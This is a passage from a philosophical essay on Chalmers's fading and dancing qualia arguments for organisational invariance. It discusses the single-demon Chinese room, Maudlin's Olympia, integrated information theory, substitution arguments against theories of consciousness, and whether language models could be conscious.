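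The demons then begin to double up. One demon takes over a neighbour's work and, to keep track of both neurons, records the state of each on a slip of paper where that neuron used to be. The mergers continue until a single demon is left, who runs around the skull updating a slip for each of the brain's estimated 86 billion neurons. Apart from its location, this system is the same as the Chinese room. Chalmers credits Douglas Hofstadter with a similar series in 1981, and John Haugeland with the comparison between the man in the room and a demon running around inside a skull.

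If the final system has no experience, either rich experience vanishes at one replacement or merger, or some intermediate system has badly faded experience but judges that the apple looks bright red. Chalmers rejects both possibilities for the reasons he gave in Joe's case. He also imagines a switch between one of the speaker's neural circuits and a backup run by demons, or by one demon with paper. If the backup produced a different experience, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour she experienced without her noticing. He concludes that the system of slips sees the same red that she saw and consciously understands Chinese.

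The replacements and the mergers matter to different opponents. Someone who thinks experience requires living neurons will say it has already gone by the time demons have replaced all the neurons, so the mergers don't affect their view. The mergers challenge someone who accepts that silicon chips, or even billions of cooperating demons, could support experience, but cannot accept that one demon with a lot of paper could.

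### What it takes to run a program

One might object that the slips only describe a brain, as a weather chart describes a storm. To answer this, Chalmers has to explain what it takes for a physical system to *implement*, or run, a program. Searle later claimed that whether a system runs a program is a matter of interpretation, so that even his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar.

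Chalmers starts with the *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a finite number of possible inputs, internal states and outputs. For each combination of input and state, a rule gives the next state and the output. The states of such a machine have no parts. A *combinatorial-state automaton* is similar, except that its overall state is a list of component states

[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

Each component of the automaton can take a finite number of values, and its rules have the same form as those of a functional organisation. Chalmers says that realising a functional organisation is almost exactly the same as implementing the matching automaton.

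A physical system implements the automaton if we can divide the system into parts, one for each of the automaton's components, and match the parts' physical states with the components' values so that current states and inputs reliably cause the next states and outputs that the automaton's rules specify.

The rules must also hold for states that the system never enters. A wall does not implement WordStar, even if one could label its successive states to match a record of the program running for ten minutes, because the wall would not have responded correctly if someone had typed a different letter.

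Chalmers adds that each component must occupy its own region of the system. The pacemaker from earlier shows why. Its three neurons, A, B and C, can each be on or off, which gives it eight overall states. We could build a dial with one position for each state and a motor that always turns it to the position for the next state. We could then say that A is "on" whenever the dial is at positions 5 to 8, and pick other groups of positions for B and C. Every rule would hold, but A, B and C would be three ways of describing one pointer, and no part of the dial would act on another as neuron A acts on neuron B. Requiring separate regions excludes the dial but allows three slips of paper.

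### Updating three slips

Suppose the demon takes over the pacemaker when all three neurons are on. He has one slip for each neuron, with boxes for its present and next values.

| Slip | Now | Rule | What the demon reads | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | On if C is off | C is on | Off |
| B | On | On if A is on | A is on | On |
| C | On | On if A and B are both on | A and B are on | On |

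After filling in the last "next" box, he goes round again and copies each "next" value into the "now" box on the same slip. That completes one update. A is off, and B and C are still on, as the neurons would be.

The demon needs both boxes because he can only write on one slip at a time, while the neurons all change together. Suppose each slip had a single box, which he overwrote. Starting with everything on, he would turn A off because C is on, then B off because A is now off, and then C off as well. The next round would turn all three back on, so the pacemaker would repeat every two steps instead of every five. If he worked from C to A instead, it would settle into a cycle of three steps. Using two boxes prevents the order in which he works from affecting the result.

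The same procedure would work for a brain, but slowly. If the demon spends one second on each slip, updating all 86 billion slips once takes him about 2,700 years. If each update covers a millisecond of brain activity, one second of looking at the apple takes a thousand updates, or about 2.7 million years, and an hour takes nearly ten billion years. One second per slip is an underestimate, because a typical neuron receives signals from thousands of others, and the demon would have to read all of their slips.

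Unless the slips of paper are much closer together than neurons are, a system with one demon has to run more slowly than a brain. Neighbouring neurons are only a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, but a tour of all of them would still be roughly a thousand kilometres long. To complete a tour every millisecond, the demon would have to travel faster than light. This matters because Chalmers is arguing about what the laws of nature allow. But the demons in his series can slow down once they have replaced the last neuron, as long as the sights and sounds that reach them slow down too.

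### Whose experience it would be

Chalmers thinks that any experience of the red apple would belong to the system made up of the slips, not to the demon. He calls the demon "a kind of causal facilitator", who makes the state of one slip affect the state of another. The demon is conscious, but this makes no difference to the system, since a simple look-up table could do his job.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, makes a similar point about pain. Suppose a program produces a toothache whenever anything runs it. We would not expect a man who ran the program by hand to feel his own tooth hurt. Any toothache would belong to a separate subject. Maudlin thinks Searle simply assumes there can be no such subject, and he rejects the Chinese room argument for this reason, although he agrees with its conclusion.

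Searle tries to rule out a separate subject by having the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The man can then leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system cannot understand any either, because it is only a part of him.

This does not follow, because something inside a person can have experiences that the person lacks. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, Chalmers says that the demon would no more share the system's experiences than he would share those of an ant that crawled into his skull. Two sets of mental processes would be going on in the same place. Chalmers also extends the series to this case by having the demon memorise the slips a few at a time. If the system's experience faded as he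 did so, the system would again be badly wrong about what it was experiencing.

Searle anticipated the appeal to two subsystems, and says that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" comes before "squoggle-squoggle". But that describes how the symbols look to the man who manipulates them, and the question is whether there is also a subject who understands what they mean. Searle adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, we would have to say that our stomachs understand things. Chalmers can agree that they do not, because a stomach lacks a brain's functional organisation.

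The memorised version causes a problem for Chalmers's definition. Real brains seem to use the same connections to store many memories. If the demon's brain did this too, the records for A and B would overlap, and the components would no longer have separate regions. Chalmers avoids the problem by giving the demon a "supermemory module" with billions of distinct locations. This is allowed in a thought experiment, but it makes the case less striking. The slips have in effect been moved inside the demon's head, and it is no harder to believe that they have a separate experience there than outside it.

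### When every influence passes through one demon

Chalmers accepts that the slips affect one another only through the demon, but he insists that they still do. If you change the "now" box on A's slip from "on" to "off", the demon will write something different on B's slip. In this sense A affects B, whether or not anybody knows what the slips stand for.

A critic might answer that the physical arrangement has nevertheless changed completely. In a brain, separate connections carry A's influence on B and on C, and a surgeon can cut one without touching the other. In the room, the same demon carries both. A diagram of all the physical interactions would be a net for the brain and a star for the room, with the demon at the centre. Chalmers gets a net in both cases by leaving the demon out of his list of components. He can point out that the links in the room are still separate in one respect,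 since crossing out one line of the demon's instructions would break the link from A to B and leave the link from A to C. But his definition specifies only what depends on what, and places no limits on how the influence travels.

Working in sequence also makes a difference if something disturbs the slips during a round. Suppose all three are on, and the demon has already written "off" as A's next value and "on" as B's. Before he gets to C, someone changes A's present value to "off". He therefore writes "off" for C and ends the round with only B on. The pacemaker's rules produce this result neither from the state before the interference nor from the state just after it. The slips therefore match the neurons only from one completed round to the next, not within a round. This problem is not specific to paper, since a stray current that hit the real pacemaker halfway through a step could also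 produce a result that the table does not predict.

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects to simulations of every kind. He says the causal structure of a computer simulating the solar system is that of hardware running an algorithm. Nothing in the computer orbits or attracts anything. The simulation mirrors the planets only formally, in that we can interpret its symbols as standing for them. Similarly, a simulated heart does not pump blood, unlike a synthetic one. Harnad thinks people make an exception for minds because only the subject can observe experience, so nobody can look at a simulated mind and see what is missing. Searle made a similar objection to the water pipes, saying that such systems copy a "formal shadow" of the brain's activity.

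Chalmers agrees that simulating a planet or a heart does not produce a real one. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, because a hurricane has to consist of moving air. But he argues that a simulation shares some properties with what it simulates. For example, a simulation of a system with a causal loop also contains a causal loop. He calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it depends only on functional organisation, and says that a good enough simulation really has all such properties. He also accuses Searle of confusing a program with the physical system that runs it. He parodies the mistake by arguing that following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake, because recipes are only symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly.

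The parody answers the objection that the slips are only symbols, but it doesn't show that experience is an organisational invariant. A cake isn't one, because it also needs flour, so even a perfect simulation of baking wouldn't produce a cake. Chalmers needs the fading and dancing qualia arguments to show that experience, like a loop, depends only on organisation.

Harnad rejects the dancing argument too, because "you get out of a premise what you put into it". He thinks a subject who lost all feeling at the flip of a switch would notice the change but be unable to show it, much like Searle's trapped patient. Chalmers's answer to Searle also applies here, since nothing written on the slips would correspond to noticing the loss.

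The mergers give Chalmers a further reply to critics who think central control matters. If running everything through one demon removes experience, either a single merger removes all of it, or a system with, say, a million demons left has faint experience but judges it to be vivid. Tononi and Koch, whose theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, already accept fading in the silicon series and could accept it here. Someone convinced by the silicon series that such errors do not occur would find it harder to accept.

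### A demon who might refuse

A demon, unlike a neuron, might choose to stop doing its job. Chalmers's definition requires the present states to cause the next ones *reliably*, and one may doubt that they do if a free agent has to carry out the steps between them.

Whether the system is a functional isomorph of a brain depends on what the demon would do, even if he has the power to do otherwise. A demon who could refuse to update the slips but never would preserves every dependency between them. If he would refuse to write anything that added to the system's pain, states that should lead to pain would no longer do so. The system would then not be an isomorph of a brain, and Chalmers's principle would not apply to it. Anyone still worried about the demon's freedom can replace him with a machine.

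A harder case is a demon who has secretly decided to stop work if two particular slips are ever on together, which never happens. He writes what a loyal demon would have written. But because he would not follow the rules for that combination of slips, his system does not, strictly speaking, implement the automaton. The principle of organisational invariance therefore does not guarantee that the system sees red, even though his decision has no effect on anything that happens.

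### Maudlin's lazy machine

Maudlin bases an argument against computational theories of consciousness on a case like this. He asks how little a machine can do while still running a program. His first machine, Klara, is ordinary except that it stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. It runs a program that, according to the computational theory, produces some conscious experience.

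Suppose we know exactly what Klara will do on one run. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara uses them. Where Klara goes back to an earlier trough, he adds a second one and connects the two with a pipe, so that they always match. On that run, Klara now moves straight along the row from left to right. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, with an arm that moves along the same row and fills or empties the correct troughs as it passes. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it does not run any interesting program by itself.

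Maudlin next puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a copy of Klara. A block of wood in the gears holds each copy at the corresponding point in the run. If a trough contained the wrong amount of water, its float would move and pull out the block, the arm would stop, and that copy of Klara would take over. Olympia would therefore respond correctly to any data, which means it runs the whole program. On the planned run, however, the floats don't move and every copy of Klara stands still throughout.

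Now suppose that the chains gradually rust until they would snap if anything pulled them. The arm moves exactly as before, but Olympia has stopped running the program, because no copy of Klara could take over. If experience required running the program, it would disappear when the chains became too weak, although nothing in the run itself had changed. Maudlin finds this incredible. He argues that the following three claims cannot all be true:

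- Running the right program is enough for a given experience.
- Nothing can have that experience unless it is running some non-trivial program.
- Experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity going on at that time.

He keeps the third claim and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

Maudlin also gives an example about brains. Suppose a perfect recording shows every neuron in someone's brain firing in the same way during two periods, but a connection that played no part in either period broke in between. The two periods involve the same activity but different dependencies. He thinks it would be absurd to suggest the person might have been conscious during the first and unconscious during the second.

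The argument is a difficulty for Chalmers because he needs facts about what a system would have done to explain why Searle's wall is not running WordStar. But it does less damage to the demon with his slips than it may seem to. Maudlin says that it does not count against a silicon brain, or even one made of water pipes, because in these systems actual activity passes from part to part in the same pattern as in a living brain. An ordinary demon meets that standard, because what he reads on A's slip affects what he writes on B's.

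A demon who had a script for the planned run would be more like Olympia's arm. Suppose he copies the next values from the script and keeps his rule book in a locked cupboard, in case a slip ever disagrees with the script. Whether he is running the program would then depend on whether the key fits a cupboard he never opens. Chalmers says that one may tighten his definition for various purposes, and he could exclude this demon by requiring that the present states actually bring about the next ones through a chain of events. Maudlin thinks that a functionalism based on active causal roles is "immensely the more plausible" view. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, defends the computational theory by arguing that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the actual computations. If so, Klara and Olympia might follow the same algorithm without carrying out the same computations.

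Tightening the definition does not deal with the secretly disloyal demon, who reads every slip. Chalmers could say that the demon's system is so nearly an isomorph that it should have nearly the same experience, which is plausible if only one rule is missing. But we could go on deleting rules that the run never uses until almost no organisation is left, without changing anything that happens in the run. If the system's experience faded along the way, its outputs would still describe a bright red apple. Mark Bishop made an argument of this kind against Chalmers in 2002.

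Chalmers can reply, as he did about falling asleep, that this series does not preserve functional organisation, so the faded subject is not in Joe's position. The reply is weaker here, because a sleepy person reacts differently from someone who is awake, whereas this subject goes through every step that a fully organised one would. Chalmers has to say that the unused rules help make the system's outputs judgements, so deleting enough of them leaves no subject who could be mistaken. That may be right, since something that could only have produced one sequence of words does not seem to be judging anything. But the system's judgements would then depend on what it would have done in other circumstances, and Maudlin's doubts about experience would apply to them too.

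### Whether slowness matters

Chalmers attributes part of the room's strangeness to its slowness. He says that if we watched a film of the slips at a high enough speed, we would see a whir of interaction that matched the activity of the neurons. Maudlin imagines an even slower system, a computer that completes one step every thousand years and spends 999 of those years with its parts scattered far apart. He finds it very odd that such a machine could be conscious, but cannot turn that intuition into an argument.

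The fading argument can deal with speed more directly than the switch in a living person's head, which is not much help here because a backup circuit has to keep up with the neurons around it. We can imagine slowing all the fast demons in the skull together, little by little, until a second of the speaker's mental life takes millions of years. Every system in this series makes the same judgements in the same order. If slowness made experience fade, some of the slower systems would have a faint experience of the apple but judge it to be vivid.

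An opponent such as Godfrey-Smith, who links experience to the brain's electrical rhythms, can accept this consequence more easily than he could accept Joe, because nobody has evidence about introspection in subjects who take a thousand years to have a thought.

Merging the demons also changes how much happens at once. While you look at an apple, electrical activity is changing throughout your brain, and you see the colour and the shape together. In the room, the demon works on one slip while billions of others lie untouched. Maudlin assumes that experience at a given time depends only on the activity at that time. This is harder to apply to the room than to a brain, because it is hard to see how one moving pencil could support a view of a whole apple. Chalmers would have to say that the experience depends on a longer stretch of activity, perhaps a full round or many rounds. That is reasonable,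 since a brain also needs time to produce an experience.

### Whether the ending counts against the argument

A valid argument can also be run backwards. If the premises together imply that the slips of paper see red, then

P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(the slips see red)

Someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the slips see red cannot give a higher probability to all the premises being true. Searle would presumably put the chance even lower and conclude that at least one premise is false.

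Chalmers gives such estimates little weight, as he did with the population of China. Maudlin agrees, although he rejects the computational theory. He refuses to argue from the strangeness of conscious windmills or beer cans, since he finds it just as hard to understand how signals in neurons could produce a toothache. We also imagine the case badly, which strengthens their point. We tend to picture a man in a room with a pile of paper, holding a conversation. The actual system would take about nine times as long as our species has existed to go through one second of seeing an apple, and nobody has experience judging what such a system feels.

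This gives us a reason to distrust the intuition that the slips feel nothing, but it also makes the introspection premise harder to rely on in their case. Our evidence for that premise comes from people who can tell us how they feel within a few seconds. It may justify some confidence that Joe, who still has half his neurons and runs at normal speed, could not be badly wrong about his own experience. It justifies much less confidence about a subject made of paper that takes 2.7 million years to do what a brain does in one second.

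## What follows if the arguments succeed

If both arguments succeed, Robot sees the same red as Dave, and so does anything else with Dave's organisation in the corresponding state. Chalmers calls this view *nonreductive functionalism*. On this view, functional organisation is enough for experience under the laws of nature, but the two need not be the same thing. Similarly, the masses of two bodies and the distance between them determine the gravitational force between them, but the force is not the same thing as the masses and the distance.

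The arguments leave open whether experience is physical. A property dualist can accept a law linking organisation to experience as an addition to physics, and a physicalist can say that experience is organisation. But the conclusion rules out the physicalist view that a headache is identical to a certain kind of neural activity, because Robot has a headache but no neurons.

Chalmers doubted in 1996 that the principle is a fundamental law. He thought it would be odd for the universe to have fundamental laws about anything as complicated as a brain's organisation, so he expected simpler laws to imply it. The principle also doesn't settle which organisations come with experience, or how simple an organisation can be before experience vanishes. It implies only that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation has the same kind of experience.

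### Why the link is not logically necessary

Some functionalists want the stronger conclusion that nobody can coherently describe a system with Dave's organisation but no experience. Chalmers gives two reasons why his arguments cannot establish this.

The arguments lead to something implausible, not to a contradiction. We seem to understand the description of Joe, even if we don't believe that anyone could be like him. A critic might say that dancing qualia are contradictory because qualia, by their nature, differ only in ways their owners can notice. Chalmers considers this controversial.

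His other reason would apply even if Joe and the dancing colours were contradictory. The arguments start from the fact that somebody, such as Dave, is conscious. At most, they could then show that the following conditional is logically necessary:

If one system with organisation F has experience E, then every system with organisation F has E.

The conditional is true even in a world physically like ours where nobody experiences anything, because no system there with organisation F has E. Yet Dave's twin in that world feels nothing. To rule this world out, a functionalist would have to show that brains like Dave's produce experience as a matter of logic, whereas we know that they do only from being conscious ourselves. If words like "pain" simply meant states with a certain functional role, absent qualia would be impossible by definition and the thought experiments would be unnecessary.

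### Behavioural duplicates and the look-up table

One objection is that the same reasoning would prove too much. Block's giant look-up table, with its stored responses, could behave exactly as Dave does. If a series of systems that all behave alike connects Dave to the table, it seems we could argue step by step that the table is conscious. Most people find that hard to believe, which suggests a flaw in the reasoning.

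Chalmers replied in 1996 that the table does not share Dave's judgements, and that the systems in between need not share them either, because they work by quite different mechanisms. A system in this series might therefore have faded experience without being wrong about it. He also doubted that anyone could get from Dave to the table in small steps. If the steps are large, it is less implausible that experience suddenly disappears at one of them.

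The doubt about small steps is weaker than it looks, because Chalmers allows a replacement chip to work by looking up its responses. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with a small lookup table, then extend the table to cover a second neuron, a third, and so on. The table records the joint state of all the neurons it has replaced. At each moment, the row for that state and the incoming signals gives the next state and the signals to send out. The rest of the brain always receives the right signals, so behaviour never changes, even when a single enormous table finally controls Dave's body. But the replaced neurons no longer have separate counterparts that affect one another.

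This table soon becomes too big to exist. If each neuron is simply on or off, ten neurons have 1,024 joint states, and each additional neuron doubles the number. A table for 270 neurons would need about 2 × 10^81 rows, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This helps Chalmers because he asks what could happen under the actual laws of nature, though those laws might allow a bigger universe.

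Otherwise, Chalmers has to rely on his reply that the subject gradually stops judging anything as the table grows, so that nobody in the series is ever both rational and badly wrong. Searle could say much the same about the silicon series, where beliefs might fade along with experience. Chalmers can answer that silicon preserves the inner process that produces a judgement, while the table removes it. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that judgement depends on inner organisation rather than on behaviour alone or on biological tissue.

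### Similar organisations

No two people have exactly the same arrangement of neurons, so the invariance principle does not strictly imply that your neighbour is conscious. Chalmers noted that the principle alone is compatible with his own organisation being the only one that gives rise to experience.

Chalmers suggested that a similar argument could fill this gap. We change the organisation of his brain a little at a time, rather than its material, so that he remains rational and keeps most of his beliefs about his experience. If his experience faded, he would become badly wrong about it, just as Joe is. So systems organised much like him are probably conscious too. This would also support his assumption that a replacement part can be slightly inaccurate without much effect on experience.

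The suggestion works well for other people. You are not a functional isomorph of yourself at twenty, but a long series of small changes connects you to that younger self, and at every waking stage you could say how you felt. You can easily imagine a similar series connecting you to your neighbour.

The argument works only while the subject keeps making judgements about experience. In a series of systems running from a person to a mouse, those judgements would presumably stop at some point, as they do when a person falls asleep, and the introspection premise would not apply after that.

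### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi first proposed in 2004, conflicts with the invariance principle. In *Integrated information theory*, Tononi (2015) starts from what he takes to be the essential properties of experience and infers what a physical system must be like to account for them. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information and measures its amount by Φ (phi). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory requires physical integration, not just functional integration.

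Roughly, Φ measures how much more a system's present state reveals about its past and future than its parts reveal separately. Suppose two units can each be on or off, and each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off now, then A was off and B was on a moment ago, so the pair carries two bits of information about its past. Neither unit's state alone reveals anything about that unit's past, so cutting the connections loses both bits. If each unit instead copied itself, the pair would still carry two bits, but separating the units would lose nothing. For larger systems, the theory uses the cut that loses the least information, as Moon and Pae (2018) explain in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*. In the version of the theory they discuss, a *feed-forward* system, whose signals never loop back, has a Φ of zero.

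Under IIT, a silicon system can be conscious. According to *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015), Tononi and Koch think that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like a brain's would be conscious, but that an ordinary digital computer emulating the same brain would not. They can therefore agree with Chalmers about a Robot built from separate chips wired as Dave's neurons were, but they disagree with him when software takes over the neurons' work. A computer that keeps a separate record for each neuron, and updates the records by the brain's rules, is an isomorph in much the same way as the demon's slips of paper, but under IIT it does not have the brain's experience.

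Cerullo uses the replacement arguments against IIT. His series is like the one in which tiny robots pass signals to software, except that the software is a feed-forward program on an ordinary computer. Under IIT, the replaced part has a Φ of zero, so the subject's experience should fade while he behaves as before. If the surgeons can switch between the neurons and the program, the experience should dance.

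In Cerullo's version, the subject would be aware of the fading but unable to report it. This repeats Searle's case of the trapped patient, and Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here too. Moon and Pae avoid this mistake. Their subject, Mary, still believes that she has a vivid experience of a red tomato, and they object to IIT because it implies that she would be rational yet systematically wrong about her own experience.

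The argument's other weakness is that it relies on a feed-forward program. In a brain, neurons affect one another in loops. A program without loops can produce the same outputs only through different internal steps, so it does not share the brain's fine-grained organisation. Someone who accepts Chalmers's reply about the look-up table can't just assume that the program preserves the subject's judgements. The argument is stronger with a program that simulates each neuron separately, loops included, since IIT still implies that an ordinary computer running that program would not be conscious.

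Tononi accepts that his theory, IIT, allows functional duplicates without experience. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, Tononi replied that the grid would be conscious. He thinks science should overrule common sense when the two conflict. Moon and Pae answer that IIT is a working hypothesis and is not well enough established to overrule common sense. They add that IIT's starting points, the supposedly self-evident properties of experience, are also intuitions, so Tononi needs a reason to trust those and dismiss the others.

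Their answer is fair, but a defender of IIT doesn't need to appeal to the authority of science. Everyone whose introspection we have been able to check has had a brain with a great deal of physical integration. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether introspection would remain accurate without that integration, just as we can't tell whether it would remain accurate without neurons.

### Swapping systems while the reports stay the same

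In *Falsification and Consciousness*, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel make a related argument about testing theories, which Hoel (2025) explains in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. A theory of consciousness predicts what a subject is experiencing from data about the subject's inner workings. Researchers test the prediction by comparing it with the experience they infer from the subject's reports and behaviour. Suppose they replace the subject with a system that works differently inside but produces the same reports. The inferred experience stays the same, so if the predicted experience changes, the two no longer match. If such a substitution is always possible, either the theory is false and no experiment is needed to show it, or the reports were never good evidence.

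Integrated information theory (IIT) is an obvious target, because a feed-forward network can reproduce the outputs of a network with loops. A theory can't avoid the problem by basing its predictions on inputs and outputs alone, because the predictions would then come from the same data as the inferences and could never disagree with them, so no experiment could count against the theory.

Kleiner and Hoel's argument, like Chalmers's, holds a subject's reports fixed while changing what is inside. Chalmers finds the result implausible because someone would be badly wrong about their own experience, while Kleiner and Hoel object that researchers could not test the theory. Their argument also covers more systems, because it allows any system with the same outputs, including a look-up table. A functionalist who says that Dave is conscious and the table is not has the same problem as IIT. The invariance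 principle itself avoids this problem because it gives only a sufficient condition for experience and makes no prediction about systems organised differently.

Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that many substitutions leave a functionalist's predictions unchanged. He adapts an example from Jake Hanson and Sara Walker, in which two circuits for a tollbooth count in a cycle of eight. Only one circuit has feedback, so the same stage of the count may appear as 100 in one and 111 in the other. IIT treats the circuits differently, but a functionalist who cares only about the eight abstract stages and how each leads to the next treats them alike. Ganesh proves that no substitution can refute this kind of functionalism.

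Ganesh's proof has a serious problem. It treats two systems as sharing a functional structure whenever they give the same outputs for all the same inputs, so it implies that a giant look-up table would have the experience of the person it copies. Ganesh denies that this makes the theory untestable, because several abstract states can produce the same output, but the objection about look-up tables still applies. Chalmers avoids that objection by including a system's separate components and their effects on one another in its functional organisation. Ganesh leaves out this detail, so the proof does not protect Chalmers's version of functionalism.

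In his 2025 paper, Hoel extends the attack to functionalism in general. For anything a program can compute, there is a shortest program that computes it. If a theory gives different results for the original program and the shortest one, substituting one for the other refutes the theory. If it always gives the same result for both, its results don't depend on how the original program works, and Hoel calls the theory trivial.

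This is a serious problem for anyone who wants reports to settle which theory is right, but it does not show that the theories are false. Scientists might have good reason to trust a person's reports but none to trust the same words from a look-up table. If so, replacing the person with the table would change the value of the evidence as well as the prediction.

### What a biological theory can still say

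In his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Block defends the possibility that biology matters to consciousness. He distinguishes a *role*, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its *realiser*, the physical mechanism that carries the pattern out. Fragility is a role, because a fragile thing breaks when you hit it. Its realiser in a wine glass is whatever feature of the material makes the glass break. Block argues that computational functionalists assume too quickly that the right computations are enough for consciousness, since the mechanisms that carry them out might matter too.

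In Block's terms, each chip in Dave's head takes over a neuron's role and is a new realiser of it. The distinction between role and realiser shows what might be lost in the replacement, but it gives no reason to think that experience depends on the realiser. If the replacement arguments succeed, experience doesn't depend on it, so Block has to resist them, as he does when he says that Joe's introspection may be malfunctioning.

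A biological theorist can accept the arguments and still hold that biology matters to consciousness. Mogensen points out that the invariance principle would be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to realise a conscious organisation. Every conscious being would then be biological. Cao suggests something similar about the brain's functions. Chalmers also allows that biochemistry matters indirectly, by helping to determine how a system is organised, as nitric oxide may do.

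A biological theorist could also exploit a gap in the arguments. Both depend on a subject who can make judgements about experience, and a mouse or a newborn baby probably makes none. If surgeons replaced a mouse's neurons one at a time and its pain faded, the mouse would not be wrong about its own experience. So someone could accept everything Chalmers says about Dave and still hold that a silicon mouse feels nothing. Chalmers would presumably object that it is arbitrary for material to matter in mice but not in people. That seems right, but it relies on the argument from simplicity, which he had hoped to improve on.

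Other recent critics accept fading. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that experience is fundamental and that only living, self-maintaining systems can be individual subjects. They think replacing neurons with chips would gradually extinguish the person while the behaviour stayed perfect. The person might feel increasingly detached, as if their thoughts were mechanical or belonged to someone else.

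They describe the argument they reject as an induction, in which each tiny replacement leaves consciousness unchanged and so the whole series does too. Chalmers says he is not making this heap argument, and their reply does not explain how Joe could be so wrong. If the person does notice the detachment, the case is the same as that of Searle's patient.

As a partial parallel, Bekkers and Ciaunica cite people with artificial limbs, one of whom compared wearing the device to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But these people can tell that something has changed, and they say so. An artificial leg does not send the nervous system the signals that the old leg sent, so their experiences are evidence about imperfect replacements, not perfect ones like Joe's chips.

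### Computers and language models

Chalmers used the invariance principle to defend what Searle called strong artificial intelligence, the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind. The arguments directly cover only a program that copies a brain neuron by neuron. Chalmers thought many other programs then become candidates for consciousness, but he left open which of them would be conscious.

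If Chalmers's arguments succeed, being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from being conscious. They do not directly show whether machines organised differently from a brain, including present-day language models, are conscious. Language models are not neuron-level copies of anyone, so the invariance principle doesn't apply to them. The argument about similar organisations would require a series of small changes from a human brain to a language model, with a rational subject who kept making judgements about experience throughout, and nobody has described such a series. It is also unclear whether a model that writes "I see red" is making a judgement or is more like the perfect actor who says the right words while thinking something else.

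Hoel argues that language models are definitely not conscious. They are much closer than brains are to look-up tables and simple feed-forward networks with the same outputs. He thinks no testable, non-trivial theory could imply that those systems are conscious, and concludes that the same is true of language models. He suggests that consciousness may require continual learning, which a deployed model lacks because its internal settings no longer change. A functionalist like Chalmers can reject the comparison, since a language model and a look-up table have very different organisations even when their outputs match. Hoel also has to assume that no facts about consciousness are beyond the reach of a testable theory, because otherwise language models could be conscious even if no such theory could imply that they are.

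Researchers disagree about when, or whether, AI will be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100. It also lists Block, Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Searle among those who think it is far off, if it is possible at all. Someone convinced by the fading and dancing qualia arguments could still agree with these sceptics that no existing machine is conscious.
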